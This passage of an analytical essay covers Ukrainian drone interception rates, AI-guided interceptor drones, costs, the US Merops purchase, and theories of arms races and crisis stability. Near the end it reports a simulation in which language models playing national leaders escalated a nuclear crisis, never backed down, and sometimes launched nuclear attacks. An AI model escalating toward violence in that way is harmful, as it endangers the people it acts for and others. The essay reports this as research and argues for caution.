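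On 6 December the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that his forces now stop 95% to 100% of ordinary Shahed-type drones, depending on the weather, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). His General Staff's figures are a little lower, at 89% for October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), and 91% for 22–28 November, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones in one week*. The November figure includes decoys, and drones that Ukraine jammed rather than shot down. Wreckage can confirm that a drone was destroyed, but it is harder to tell whether jamming stopped a drone or only diverted it.

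The jet-powered drones can reach 600 kilometres an hour, more than three times the speed of the propeller type. Russia used about five times as many in July as in June, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*. In September Ukraine shot down or jammed just over 1,500 of the 2,730 that Russia launched, or 55%, according to UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026). The General Staff reported 66% for October and 77% for a week in late November. Drapatyi said at a press conference on 6 December that the rate was at least 80%. He gave no count, but his figure is close to the one for November.

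Some published interception rates are far from typical. On 30 September Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jet-powered Shahed drones in twelve hours, a record 84%, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). Two days earlier President Zelensky had said that the average in large attacks was 57% for jet-powered drones and only 70% for standard ones. If standard drones get through that much more often than usual in large attacks, the defences are probably running short of time or ammunition, as Hughes's salvo equation would predict.

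The General Staff also said in late October that Ukraine had stopped nearly 60% of one jet model, the Geran-4, over three months. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* noted that the General Staff gave no figure for the newer Geran-5, which flies higher and faster. The overall rate could fall again if Russia replaces the Geran-4 with the Geran-5.

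Russia's figures for its own defences are less useful. Its defence ministry claimed to have shot down 15,800 Ukrainian drones in November, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). Without knowing how many drones Ukraine launched, we can't tell whether this reflects an excellent defence or a poor one facing a very large attack.

### More interceptions, but almost as many drones getting through

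Russia launched more jets each month while Ukraine was learning to stop them. The General Staff reported that Ukraine stopped 4,859 of 6,473 drones in October. That total combines both types, but its separate rates for each type imply that about 3,900 of the drones were jets. The air force's tally of 2,688 jets destroyed that month, in UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026), is reasonably consistent with that estimate.

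| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per day | Share stopped | Jets getting through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 91 | 55% | 41 |
| October | about 127 | 66% | about 43 |
| 22–28 November | 161 | 77% | 36 |

If Ukraine had intercepted jets at September's rate in November, about 72 a day would have got past its defences. Better defence halved that number, but Russia launched 77% more drones a day, so Ukraine was only slightly safer from jets than in September. One week may also be unrepresentative. On the night after it ended, Ukraine stopped 101 of 140 drones of all types, or 72%.

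A defence that stops a larger share of attacks does not necessarily keep more people alive, because some drones that get through hit nothing and others cause very different amounts of harm. Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ посилює денні удари по Україні* (2026) reported that a single jet drone struck a commuter train in Dnipro on 29 October and killed at least 14 people. The United Nations found that civilian deaths that month were 95% higher than in October 2025. British Defence Intelligence, quoted by Kyiv Post, estimated that Russia launched about 5,300 attack drones in October 2025, so drone launches seem to have grown much more slowly than deaths. However, ballistic missiles also killed many people, and the two drone counts may not cover the same types of drone.

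### How an interceptor drone hits its target

An interceptor drone costs far less than a missile, but it needs help to find its target. LB.ua's *Сам дрон це лише патрон* ("The drone itself is only a cartridge", 2026) describes an evening with crews learning to use interceptor drones.

The JEDI Shahed Hunter, which Ukraine's defence ministry approved in March 2026, is a typical design. It weighs just over four kilograms, has four rotors and flies at more than 350 kilometres an hour. A network of radars does most of the searching and sends the attacker's position to a ground station, where an operator decides whether to launch the interceptor and directs it towards the target. Once the target comes into view of the interceptor's ordinary or thermal camera, software can identify it, follow it and steer into it without further help, according to the ministry's description in Dagens' *The JEDI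 Strikes Back*.

Steering into a moving object is a fairly old problem. If the target stays at the same bearing while the distance shrinks, the two aircraft will collide. Many guided missiles therefore measure how fast the line to the target is rotating, and turn to cancel the rotation. In the usual formula,

a = N × V × ω

where a is the sideways acceleration, V is the closing speed, ω is how fast the line to the target rotates, and N is a constant, usually between three and five. An interceptor's camera can supply ω, because a target that is off course drifts across the picture. The hard part for the software is recognising a few warm pixels as a drone and not losing them against clouds.

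How long a pilot has to correct an interceptor's course depends on the direction of approach. Merops, an interceptor from Eric Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy, flies at about 280 kilometres an hour. Chasing a Shahed that flies at 180, it closes the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which gives the pilot time to correct a mistake. It is too slow to chase a jet flying at 600. So is the JetKiller, a newer model from the Ukrainian firm Skyfall, which reaches 370, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian defense firm Skyfall unveils new 'JetKiller' interceptor drone* (2026). The JetKiller has to get in front of the jet and meet it nearly head-on, so the two close the last 500 metres in under two seconds. They come 135 metres closer in the half second that a pilot might take to react. If the interceptor misses, it cannot turn round and catch up.

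Terminal guidance is therefore much more valuable against jets than against propeller drones. Skyfall advertises that its program can "detect and capture enemy targets faster than the human eye", and even a small speed advantage would matter against a jet.

Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster drones can also cut the time gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. The drones' higher speed alone would cut it only to about 18 seconds, so in the worst cases the crews presumably also detect the drone later or have it in range for a shorter distance.

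### How much of the recovery came from AI

Drapatyi said that crewed, American-made F-16 fighters bring down 40% of the jet drones. Guns, surface-to-air missiles, jammers, other fighters and interceptor drones account for part of the rest.

The General Staff said in late October that some of the new interceptors it was testing had shot down dozens of Geran jets. Even 100 would be less than 4% of the jets the air force counted as destroyed in October alone, so the new designs cannot explain much of the improvement up to then. Ukraine's one-day record of 84% also came a day after Zelensky announced the first working prototypes of weapons built specifically to shoot down jets.

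The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, takes a more favourable view of interceptor drones. It thinks they have been Ukraine's most successful defence against jet-powered drones and are its best chance of keeping the interception rate high. Older interceptors may be doing more than the General Staff's remark about new ones suggests. It also isn't clear how many interceptors use AI. TSN's *Украина сбивала меньше реактивных дронов из-за ограничений Starshield* (2026) describes one jet-powered model, the F-Jet 80, as using AI guidance, while Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* says that its maker still plans to add it.

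An interruption in October offers a rough test. Many interceptors depend on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to connect to their operators. In the middle of the month, terminals stopped working when they moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the service, said he had ordered the restriction because Ukraine was using the service for attacks, in breach of its terms. A Ukrainian defence ministry insider disputed this account, according to Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026).

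UNN's *Starshield outages reduced the Ukrainian Armed Forces' interception of Russian drones* (2026) reported an ISW estimate that the interception rate for jet drones fell from 77% to about 74% between 14 and 24 October. Both figures are well above the General Staff's 66% for the month, possibly because they cover different days. For the same number launched, the fall would have let about 13% more jet drones through. If interceptors using Starshield had been making half the kills and had all stopped working, the rate would have dropped to around 38%. So either they were making far fewer than half, or many kept flying by other means, or fighters and guns made up the difference. Changes in the weather and the size of the raids could also have hidden part of the effect.

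An interceptor that completed an attack without an operator would rely less on its satellite link, and so be less vulnerable to jamming. This argument for autonomy is stronger for defence than for attack because the target drone has nobody on board. But Ukraine's own F-16s hunt the same drones in the same airspace. Software that chose what to ram would have only two seconds to distinguish a drone from an F-16 because they approach so fast, and a mistake could kill one of the pilots who carry out many of the interceptions.

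AI guidance probably accounts for only a small part of the recovery up to October, and perhaps for more of it since. Outsiders could measure its share only if Ukraine published launches and kills for each type of weapon, with the guidance software on and off, but Ukraine has good reasons to keep those figures from Russia.

### What each interceptor costs

Ukraine's home-grown interceptors cost $1,000 to $3,000 each and a Merops about $15,000, while a Shahed costs $30,000 to $50,000, according to Military Times' *Video purportedly shows Ukrainian unit running down Russian Shahed* (2026). TSN gives prices for weapons fast enough to stop a jet.

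| Weapon | Price each | Number that $1 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian interceptor for propeller drones | $1,000–3,000 | 333–1,000 |
| F-Jet 80 | about $7,000 | about 140 |
| Merops | about $15,000 | about 67 |
| Other fast interceptor drones | $20,000–70,000 | 14–50 |
| Air-to-air missile | about $1 million | 1 |
| Patriot missile | more than $3 million | none |

Defenders have a large cost advantage against propeller drones. Military Times puts Ukraine's best ratio of drone cost to interceptor cost at 85 to 1, although the prices it quotes give at most 50 to 1. A $3,000 interceptor that hits one time in five would cost $15,000 per kill, half the price of the cheapest Shahed. The $15,000 Merops interceptor has less room for error, since it has to hit about half the time to cost no more per kill than a $30,000 drone.

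Russia made most of this cheap stock much less useful by switching to jets. The next cheapest weapons cost roughly 7 to 70 times as much, unless the F-Jet 80 works and sells at its advertised price. If F-16s brought down 40% of October's jets using one missile per jet, the missiles alone cost over $1 billion. Ukraine was also short of air-to-air missiles, according to Drapatyi. Pilots can use the F-16's gun instead, but the ISW warns that this takes great skill and endangers the pilot and aircraft.

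Production may matter more than price. Skyfall hopes to make 50,000 JetKillers a month, and a tenth of that would be enough for one per jet at Russia's late November launch rate. But the head of an interceptor project at Dignitas, a Ukrainian charity, told LB.ua that some companies had rushed into the business and asked for help testing drones that "didn't even fly properly". Money has also limited production. A Ukrainian official told Axios that the country could afford to make only half of what its factories could produce (*U.S. dismissed Ukraine deal for anti-Iran drone tech last year*, 2026).

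### Merops and the war with Iran

Merops is the best-known interceptor outside Ukraine, but its combat record is hard to establish. Ukrainian forces first used it in June 2024, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Deploys Ukraine-Tested Merops Interceptor at Scale to Counter Iranian Shahed Drones*. Its reported kills there number more than 1,000, nearly 1,900 or more than 4,000, depending on the source, and the highest figure comes from a German firm that helps produce it. UNITED24 Media relays an estimated success rate of about 95%.

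In November 2025 the American general Curtis King said that Merops accounted for 40% of all Shaheds destroyed in Ukraine. That is hard to reconcile with other reports of 1,900 Merops kills over a much longer period. Russia launched about 5,300 attack drones in October 2025. If Ukraine stopped 80% of them, a 40% share would be about 1,700 kills in that month alone. King may have meant a particular area or a shorter time.

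Merops has also had failures. One missed in a Romanian field test in April 2026, and the military blamed "target maneuvering". Footage from mid-June showed others failing to bring down a Russian drone. Attackers can easily make drones weave, so how well Merops hits weaving drones probably matters more than its record against drones that flew straight.

American forces went into the war with Iran in late February 2026 with few weapons suited to stopping cheap drones. They fired hundreds of Patriot missiles at Shahed drones. A US official called the response to the drones "disappointing", according to Associated Press reporting in Fortune (2026).

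On 1 March, the second day of the war, a drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. They had sheltered in bunkers from seven in the morning, but at about 9.38 a loudspeaker announced the all-clear and they took off their helmets. About 20 minutes later, the drone came through the roof of their command post. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the army's report found that no radar had detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. The drone was a jet-powered Shahed and dived almost vertically, according to ABP Live's *US Defences Failed To Detect Iranian Jet-Powered Drone Before Kuwait Strike*.

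Better interceptors would not have helped, because nobody had detected the drone. The Washington Post reported that the port had several drone defence systems, but one soldier told investigators that he knew of no air defence there.

The US Army responded by buying 13,000 Merops in eight days for about $195 million, the price of some 65 Patriot missiles. In April the army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Congress that they had "protected U.S. troops", but he didn't say how many Shaheds they had shot down, as 45eNord.ca's *Des drones intercepteurs bon marché éprouvés en Ukraine ont protégé les troupes* (2026) noted. Business Insider later reported that American forces had first used Merops in combat in Kuwait in July, with at least one confirmed kill, according to RBC-Ukraine's *США сбили "Шахед" дроном-перехватчиком, который протестировали в Украине*. If so, it is unclear what Driscoll meant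 in April. He may have meant that having the interceptors in place let commanders take fewer precautions elsewhere. Iranian attacks killed at least four more American servicemembers that July.

One kill is almost no evidence of how well American crews use Merops, but the army did buy it quickly. Newdick (2026) reports in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record* that the army made it a formal programme in 142 days, a fair example of the faster counter-drone buying Hegseth wants.

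### Microwave weapons and rockets

A microwave weapon might stop many drones at once, because its beam can disable every drone it covers by creating electrical currents in their circuits.

The results so far come mainly from trials. In August 2025 the American company Epirus said that its Leonidas weapon had disabled 49 small drones with one pulse at a demonstration in Indiana. Britain's defence ministry said the same year that soldiers testing a similar radio-frequency weapon had defeated two swarms in a single engagement, and more than 100 drones across all the trials. It put the cost at about ten pence a shot. Both weapons were used against small drones on a test range, where the testers controlled when the drones came and from which direction.

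The British weapon reached about one kilometre. A beam spreads out as it travels, so reaching twice as far with the same antenna takes four times the power. A jet-powered drone at 600 kilometres an hour crosses one kilometre in six seconds. If its electronics failed 500 metres up, it could travel more than a kilometre forward as it fell, and perhaps still hit the town it was aimed at. Microwaves therefore look more promising for protecting a base from a swarm of small quadcopters than for protecting a city from Gerans. Designers can also shield a drone's circuits, though this adds weight and expense.

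Another approach is to give one interceptor several shots. *BAE brings multi-shot laser-precision missiles to quadcopter interceptors* (Szondy, 2026) describes a test at a US Air Force base in which BAE Systems armed a large quadcopter with three laser-guided rockets for use against drones. This is a modest step towards the reusable defenders that Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind, but nobody has yet tried it in combat against a mass attack.

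### Flaws in the networks behind the weapons

Interceptors also rely on radars, radios and command software, which an enemy can attack without launching anything. AI has recently made it harder to defend against such attacks, because language models find software flaws faster than the people responsible can repair them. If a model finds 50 real flaws a week and a team can fix 10, the backlog grows by 40 a week. An intruder with a similar model may need only one of those flaws to break in.

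General-purpose models did this, not narrow ones built for a single task, so it applies to interceptors only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because fixing a flaw stops every later attack that uses it, while shooting down a drone leaves the next one just as dangerous. But in both cases the defender can have excellent tools and still fall behind because people, factories or procedures are too slow to use them. For example, an army that can write a new guidance program in a week gains little if installing it takes six months.

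The Starshield restriction came from the supplier changing what the service allowed, not from a software flaw, but it had some of the same effect. UA.News' *Disruptions to Starshield's operations could make it harder to repel* (2026) cited two sources in Ukraine's military leadership who said the country lost more drones and had to cancel some missions. Zelensky said on 24 October that the service was back at its earlier speed, TSN reported.

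### What would show defence winning or losing

The number of jets getting through each day is a better guide than the interception rate. At the late November pace of 161 launches a day, intercepting 90%, Zelensky's target, would let through 16, less than half the recent number. If that lasted through the winter, defence would clearly be gaining. But if Russia doubled its launches, Ukraine would need to intercept nearly 89% to keep the number getting through at its November level.

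The number of drones getting through could also fall because Russia is running short of them. In UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* (2026), the aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse said in November that Russia planned to build at least 3,000 jet drones a month by the end of the year. Russia was already launching about 4,800 a month, so either its factories have exceeded the plan or it is using up a stockpile. Comparing interception rates in raids of similar size would help to distinguish better defence from weaker attacks.

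If interceptors costing a few thousand dollars took over most of the kills that F-16s now make, that would be a good sign for defence. If the interception rate stayed at 80% only because allies kept sending million-dollar missiles, Ukraine would be relying on a defence that few countries could afford. A sharp drop in the rate on nights with the heaviest attacks would be a bad sign, even if the monthly average stayed high.

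The speed of recovery matters too. Jets came into heavy use in July, and Ukraine took until December to stop four in five of them. If the Geran-5 or its successor pushes the interception rate back towards 55% and Ukraine recovers in two months, its defences will have adapted faster than before. But if Russia can introduce a new type every four months and Ukraine still needs five to counter it, Russia will usually be ahead, however good each countermeasure eventually is.

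## Does competition in these weapons make war more likely?

Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they began adapting to each other's drones. For countries at peace, such as the United States and China, the worry is that the same kind of competition could help start a war that neither government wants.

### Jervis's four cases

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), using Britain's navy before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but any navy that could do this could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. German leaders therefore had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

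Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended partly on whether attack or defence had the advantage, and partly on whether others could tell weapons for defence from weapons for attack. Together these two factors give four cases. When judging which has the advantage, the relative cost of attack and defence matters most for arms races. In a crisis, it matters more whether a government would do better to strike first with the weapons it already has.

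| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Very dangerous: even peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | States still alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe |
| **Attack and defence look different** | Aggression can succeed, but peaceful states can show their intentions and get some warning | Very stable: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

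Defence had the advantage in 1914, as trench warfare soon showed, but Europe's leaders remembered Bismarck's quick victories and expected the side that attacked first to win. Partly because of this mistake, Europe resembled the most dangerous case. Jervis thought it would have been in the safest case if its leaders had understood their own weapons. What governments believe about AI weapons could therefore matter as much as how well the weapons work.

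### Where drones and interceptors fit

Attack drones and interceptors share technology, so they seem to belong in the top row of the table, where offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart. But an interceptor that depends on a separate radar is fairly easy to tell from an attack drone. Jervis considered immobile things, such as fortifications, the clearest examples of defence, and nets and fixed radars fit that description well.

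Mobile defences are harder to classify. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons covering the battlefield, and interceptor crews could protect an advancing army in the same way.

Attack has the advantage in some tasks and defence in others. In Ukraine, cheap drones make it hard for either army to gather vehicles and advance, which favours defence in Jervis's sense of holding territory. Long-range raids are more evenly balanced, since Ukraine can stop propeller-driven drones cheaply but struggles to afford enough defences against jets. A surprise attack on parked aircraft strongly favours the attacker, as Ukraine showed with the drones it smuggled into Russia in 2025. Two countries could therefore be fairly safe from invasion by each other and still have a strong reason to attack each other's air bases first.

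### A race in which carelessness pays

Competition could also be dangerous because it encourages governments to neglect safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is

c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

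Suppose e is 0.5 and two states, Red and Blue, both know that their capabilities are 1 and 0.8. If Red chooses a safety level of 0.4, it scores 0.6. Blue can beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it less than a 20% chance of success. If Blue lets Red win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, for an expected value of 0.2. Blue therefore gains nothing by overtaking Red.

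If Red raised its safety level to 0.5, Blue could win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth more to Blue than the 0.25 it could expect from letting Red win, so Blue would cut its precautions and overtake Red. The highest safety level Red can choose without provoking this is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

When both sides know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If Red's lead doubled to 0.4, the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. If the lead stayed at 0.2 but e rose to 1, the chance of disaster would increase to 80%.

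Knowing more can make the race more dangerous, because competitors who know that a race is close have more reason to cut corners. If e is 1 and the two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, but 67% when each team knows both. Adding competitors also raises the chance, to 80% with five teams that know no capabilities.

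These figures don't carry over directly to narrow weapons. In the model, the race happens once and a disaster is equally bad for everyone. In drone warfare, a side that falls behind can recover within months, as Ukraine largely did against jets, so the other side gains less from being careless to get ahead once. A faulty interceptor also endangers the army that bought it, which gives commanders a reason to test it.

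If the race has no end point, the pressure to hurry may never end. Some of the harm from a badly tested weapon also falls on foreign civilians, and a government that cares little about them may take more risks than the model predicts. The model assumes a single decisive prize, which fits best if one breakthrough could let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

### Striking first before losing your weapons

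A government might start a war because it fears that waiting would be worse. Suppose a leader values peace at 100, striking first at 40, and being struck first at 0. He should wait unless he thinks there is more than a 60% chance that the enemy is about to attack. If enough of his weapons could survive an attack, being struck first might be worth 30 instead, and the threshold would rise to about 86%.

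Altmann and Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that swarms would make striking first more tempting. Swarms are cheap, risk no pilots and can attack from many directions at once. Small drones carry little explosive, but they could damage antennas or sensors, or kill political and military leaders.

Supporters of building these weapons quickly reply that strong forces deter attacks. Drones may also make it safer to wait than to strike first, because thousands of them hidden in ordinary vans are much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than fifty bombers at two air bases. The temptation to strike first comes mainly from valuable targets gathered in a few places, so putting aircraft in shelters would probably do more to calm a crisis than buying another thousand attack drones.

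### Automatic weapons reacting to each other

Altmann and Sauer also worry about accidents. Suppose two rival swarms are close together during a crisis, and both are programmed to return fire immediately. If one mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fires, the other will fire back, and a battle will be under way before any officer understands why. Neither side could have tested how the swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software.

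On 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs helped cause a sudden crash in share prices on the New York Stock Exchange. Automatic rules suspended trading and stopped the fall. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a similar "flash war" between automated weapons might have no such safeguard, because nobody can impose a pause on enemies.

How strongly each side responds determines whether an accident spreads. If every shot triggers an average of 1.5 shots in reply, one mistaken shot leads to about 58 in the tenth round of replies. If the average is 0.5, the exchange dies out after about one extra shot. Commanders could keep this average low by letting machines fire automatically at incoming weapons but not at the ships or bases that launched them.

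Flight time also slows fighting, so Scharre expects an exchange of long-range missiles to last hours, even with AI. That may give leaders time to talk, but the deaths of sailors in the first minute could make it politically harder to stop. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine leaders who, to look tough, program automatic counterattacks that they then cannot reverse without looking weak. The scenario is invented and so isn't evidence, but the political trap it describes is believable.

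No known war has started this way, but that is only mildly reassuring because rival armies have seldom kept large autonomous swarms close together in peacetime. Altmann and Sauer say that the danger arises only when both sides have such weapons, so it should grow as the technology spreads.

### When no soldiers die

Democratic governments worry about their soldiers being killed. If machines do the fighting, leaders may use force in disputes they would otherwise have left alone. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a 2025 report by a Harvard study group, lists this lower threshold for war among the main risks of military AI.

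The evidence is mixed. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, examined Russian public support for military intervention in a proposed scenario. Robotic technology had no significant effect on support, while moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the worry that these weapons make war more likely, but it covers only one country and one scenario. It also measures only public opinion, and leaders might become bolder even if the public doesn't.

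Losing a machine can also be easier to forgive than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Drones may therefore make small attacks more common but some of them less likely to grow into wars.

Most wars that begin with drones will still put the attacker's own people in danger. The United States could attack Iran from a distance in 2026, but it lost soldiers to a drone strike in Kuwait. Leaders are probably most tempted to start such a war when the target cannot hit back.

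### Could AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

The gravest risk is that AI could threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Countries protect this ability by hiding some of their missiles on submarines or moving lorries. If a government thought its rival could find all of these missiles, it might fire them early in a crisis rather than lose them. *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (Defense One, 2018) reports that a RAND group of experts raised this concern.

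*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how such a search might work. Drones could watch for mobile launchers while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way out. The US Navy's research office has also tried to build ocean datasets and use reinforcement learning to track targets better than people can.

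Finding a launcher isn't enough to destroy it. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and the launcher drives away at 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within about 13 kilometres of where it was found. The attacker would have to keep watching it and update the missile's course, or have a weapon much closer.

The attacker would also have to succeed almost everywhere. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%. The real chances wouldn't be independent. A very good tracking program might find every launcher, or a single trick might hide them all, and the attacker couldn't find out which would happen without starting a nuclear war. A missile shield could stop the missiles from a few surviving launchers, which helps explain why the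 superpowers limited shields in 1972.

Decoys make the search much harder. If a country with 100 real launchers adds 400 fake ones that the attacker's software cannot tell from the real ones, an attacker with enough missiles for 100 targets would hit about 20 real launchers. A good decoy might need to give off heat and radio signals and drive around, but it would still cost far less than a nuclear missile. The defender can also use tunnels and bad weather to hide its launchers.

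Submarines are probably safer still. Small underwater drones have limited batteries, and communicating through seawater is difficult, so a sensor that detected a submarine might not be able to send that information quickly. Watching enough of the ocean would take a very large number of sensors, and a single submarine that survived an attack could destroy many cities.

Scharre thinks a successful disarming strike is extremely unlikely, but that a country might still feel vulnerable to one and build more weapons. He believes China's nuclear build-up is partly a response to American drones, satellites and other technology. Jervis saw a related problem with hunting submarines. A country could reassure its rivals by not developing ways to find their missile submarines, but it needs to hunt submarines that might attack its shipping. The two tasks differ enough that a country could build a force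 that only protects shipping, though it would be difficult to design.

A frightened country might also take more risks with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, could be more tempted by automation than countries confident they can retaliate. Russia's planned nuclear-armed underwater drone, once called Status-6, may be an example. RAND (2020) describes it as travelling at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and avoiding anti-submarine defences by itself. At that speed it would take two and a half days to cover 6,000 kilometres, so it seems better suited to retaliation than to a surprise attack. But it would be hard to recall, because its commanders could barely contact it.

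### What Petrov did

On a September night in 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a Soviet satellite warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Petrov knew the system was new and might not work properly. He also thought an American surprise attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not detected any. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

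Petrov used information that the warning system didn't have. An automatic system might not have checked whether a five-missile attack made sense, or whether its sensors were too new to trust.

Doubt was also justified statistically. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but raises one false alarm a year, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. Even if AI reduced false alarms to one a decade, about 99% of alarms would still be false. A real attack is more likely during a severe crisis, so an alarm is more credible then, but a mistake is also more likely to start a war.

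Relying on the next officer to doubt an alarm as Petrov did would be a mistake. Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. He was suspicious partly because he expected the equipment to fail. An officer who had used an excellent AI system for ten years might be much more likely to believe its warnings.

Scharre suggests using AI to look for reasons why an alarm might be false, such as a training tape in the system or a scientific rocket launch. This seems much safer than asking it to estimate the probability of an attack, because there are no real examples of nuclear surprise attacks to train it on. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Intelligence officers had incentives to file reports, so they supplied bad data, and better software would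 not have fixed that problem.

### Crisis simulations

Researchers can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so they use games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND game in which people directed forces that included autonomous weapons during an imagined conflict in East Asia. The weapons' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had, a signal that an opponent could easily misread. One game can reveal a possible danger but not how likely it is, and Wong and colleagues recommended testing more scenarios.

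More recent simulations have replaced the human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and the conflict sped up when both sides' threats were highly credible. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever withdrew or accommodated its opponent. Large-scale nuclear attacks occasionally occurred. In an earlier Stanford exercise, cited in the Belfer Center report, language models also escalated unpredictably without human supervision.

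These results are a good reason not to let such models manage a crisis. They are much weaker evidence about narrow weapons, since a program that guides an interceptor cannot issue an ultimatum. The models also had only the information the game provided, nothing real was at stake, and newer models might behave differently. The results would be more relevant if officers under pressure relied on a language model to choose targets for their narrow weapons.

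### Have arms races led to wars?

The usual example of an arms race ending in war is the competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before the First World War. But the United States and the Soviet Union built far more destructive weapons without fighting each other directly.

Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre used, studied 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but in only three of the other 71. Wallace counted each pair of countries in the world wars separately, so a few large wars produced many of the cases, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. The political scientist Paul Diehl later counted differently and found that only about a quarter of the disputes after a mutual build-up led to war. Most of the wars in Diehl's data did not follow such a build-up.

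Researchers still disagree about whether arms races cause wars, partly because it is hard to separate cause from effect. Countries that expect to fight buy more weapons, so an arms race may come before a war without causing it. Copying a new drone program also takes much less time than building the battleships, armies and missiles of past arms races. History therefore gives some reason to worry about competition in AI weapons, but no reliable estimate of how much it raises the risk of war.

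Restraint can also fail. Jervis pointed out that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as someone with limited grievances they could satisfy, partly because of how they explained the First World War. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that Jervis later argued the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War either. American analysts can count Chinese drones but cannot tell from the number whether Beijing fears an attack or is planning one. Aircraft shelters and well-hidden missile submarines make sense in either case, because they make a surprise attack less rewarding and do little to help a country carry one out.

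## Could limits be agreed and checked?

A country can build aircraft shelters on its own, but limits on autonomous weapons help much less unless rivals accept them too. Limits also last longer if someone would notice a rival breaking them. Governments tried to agree on limits in Geneva in November 2026 and partly succeeded.

### The Geneva conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons hold a review conference every five years, and this one began on 16 November. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on such a protocol. The talks ran through the final night, and on the morning of 21 November governments agreed to less than the campaigners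 and these seven countries had sought.

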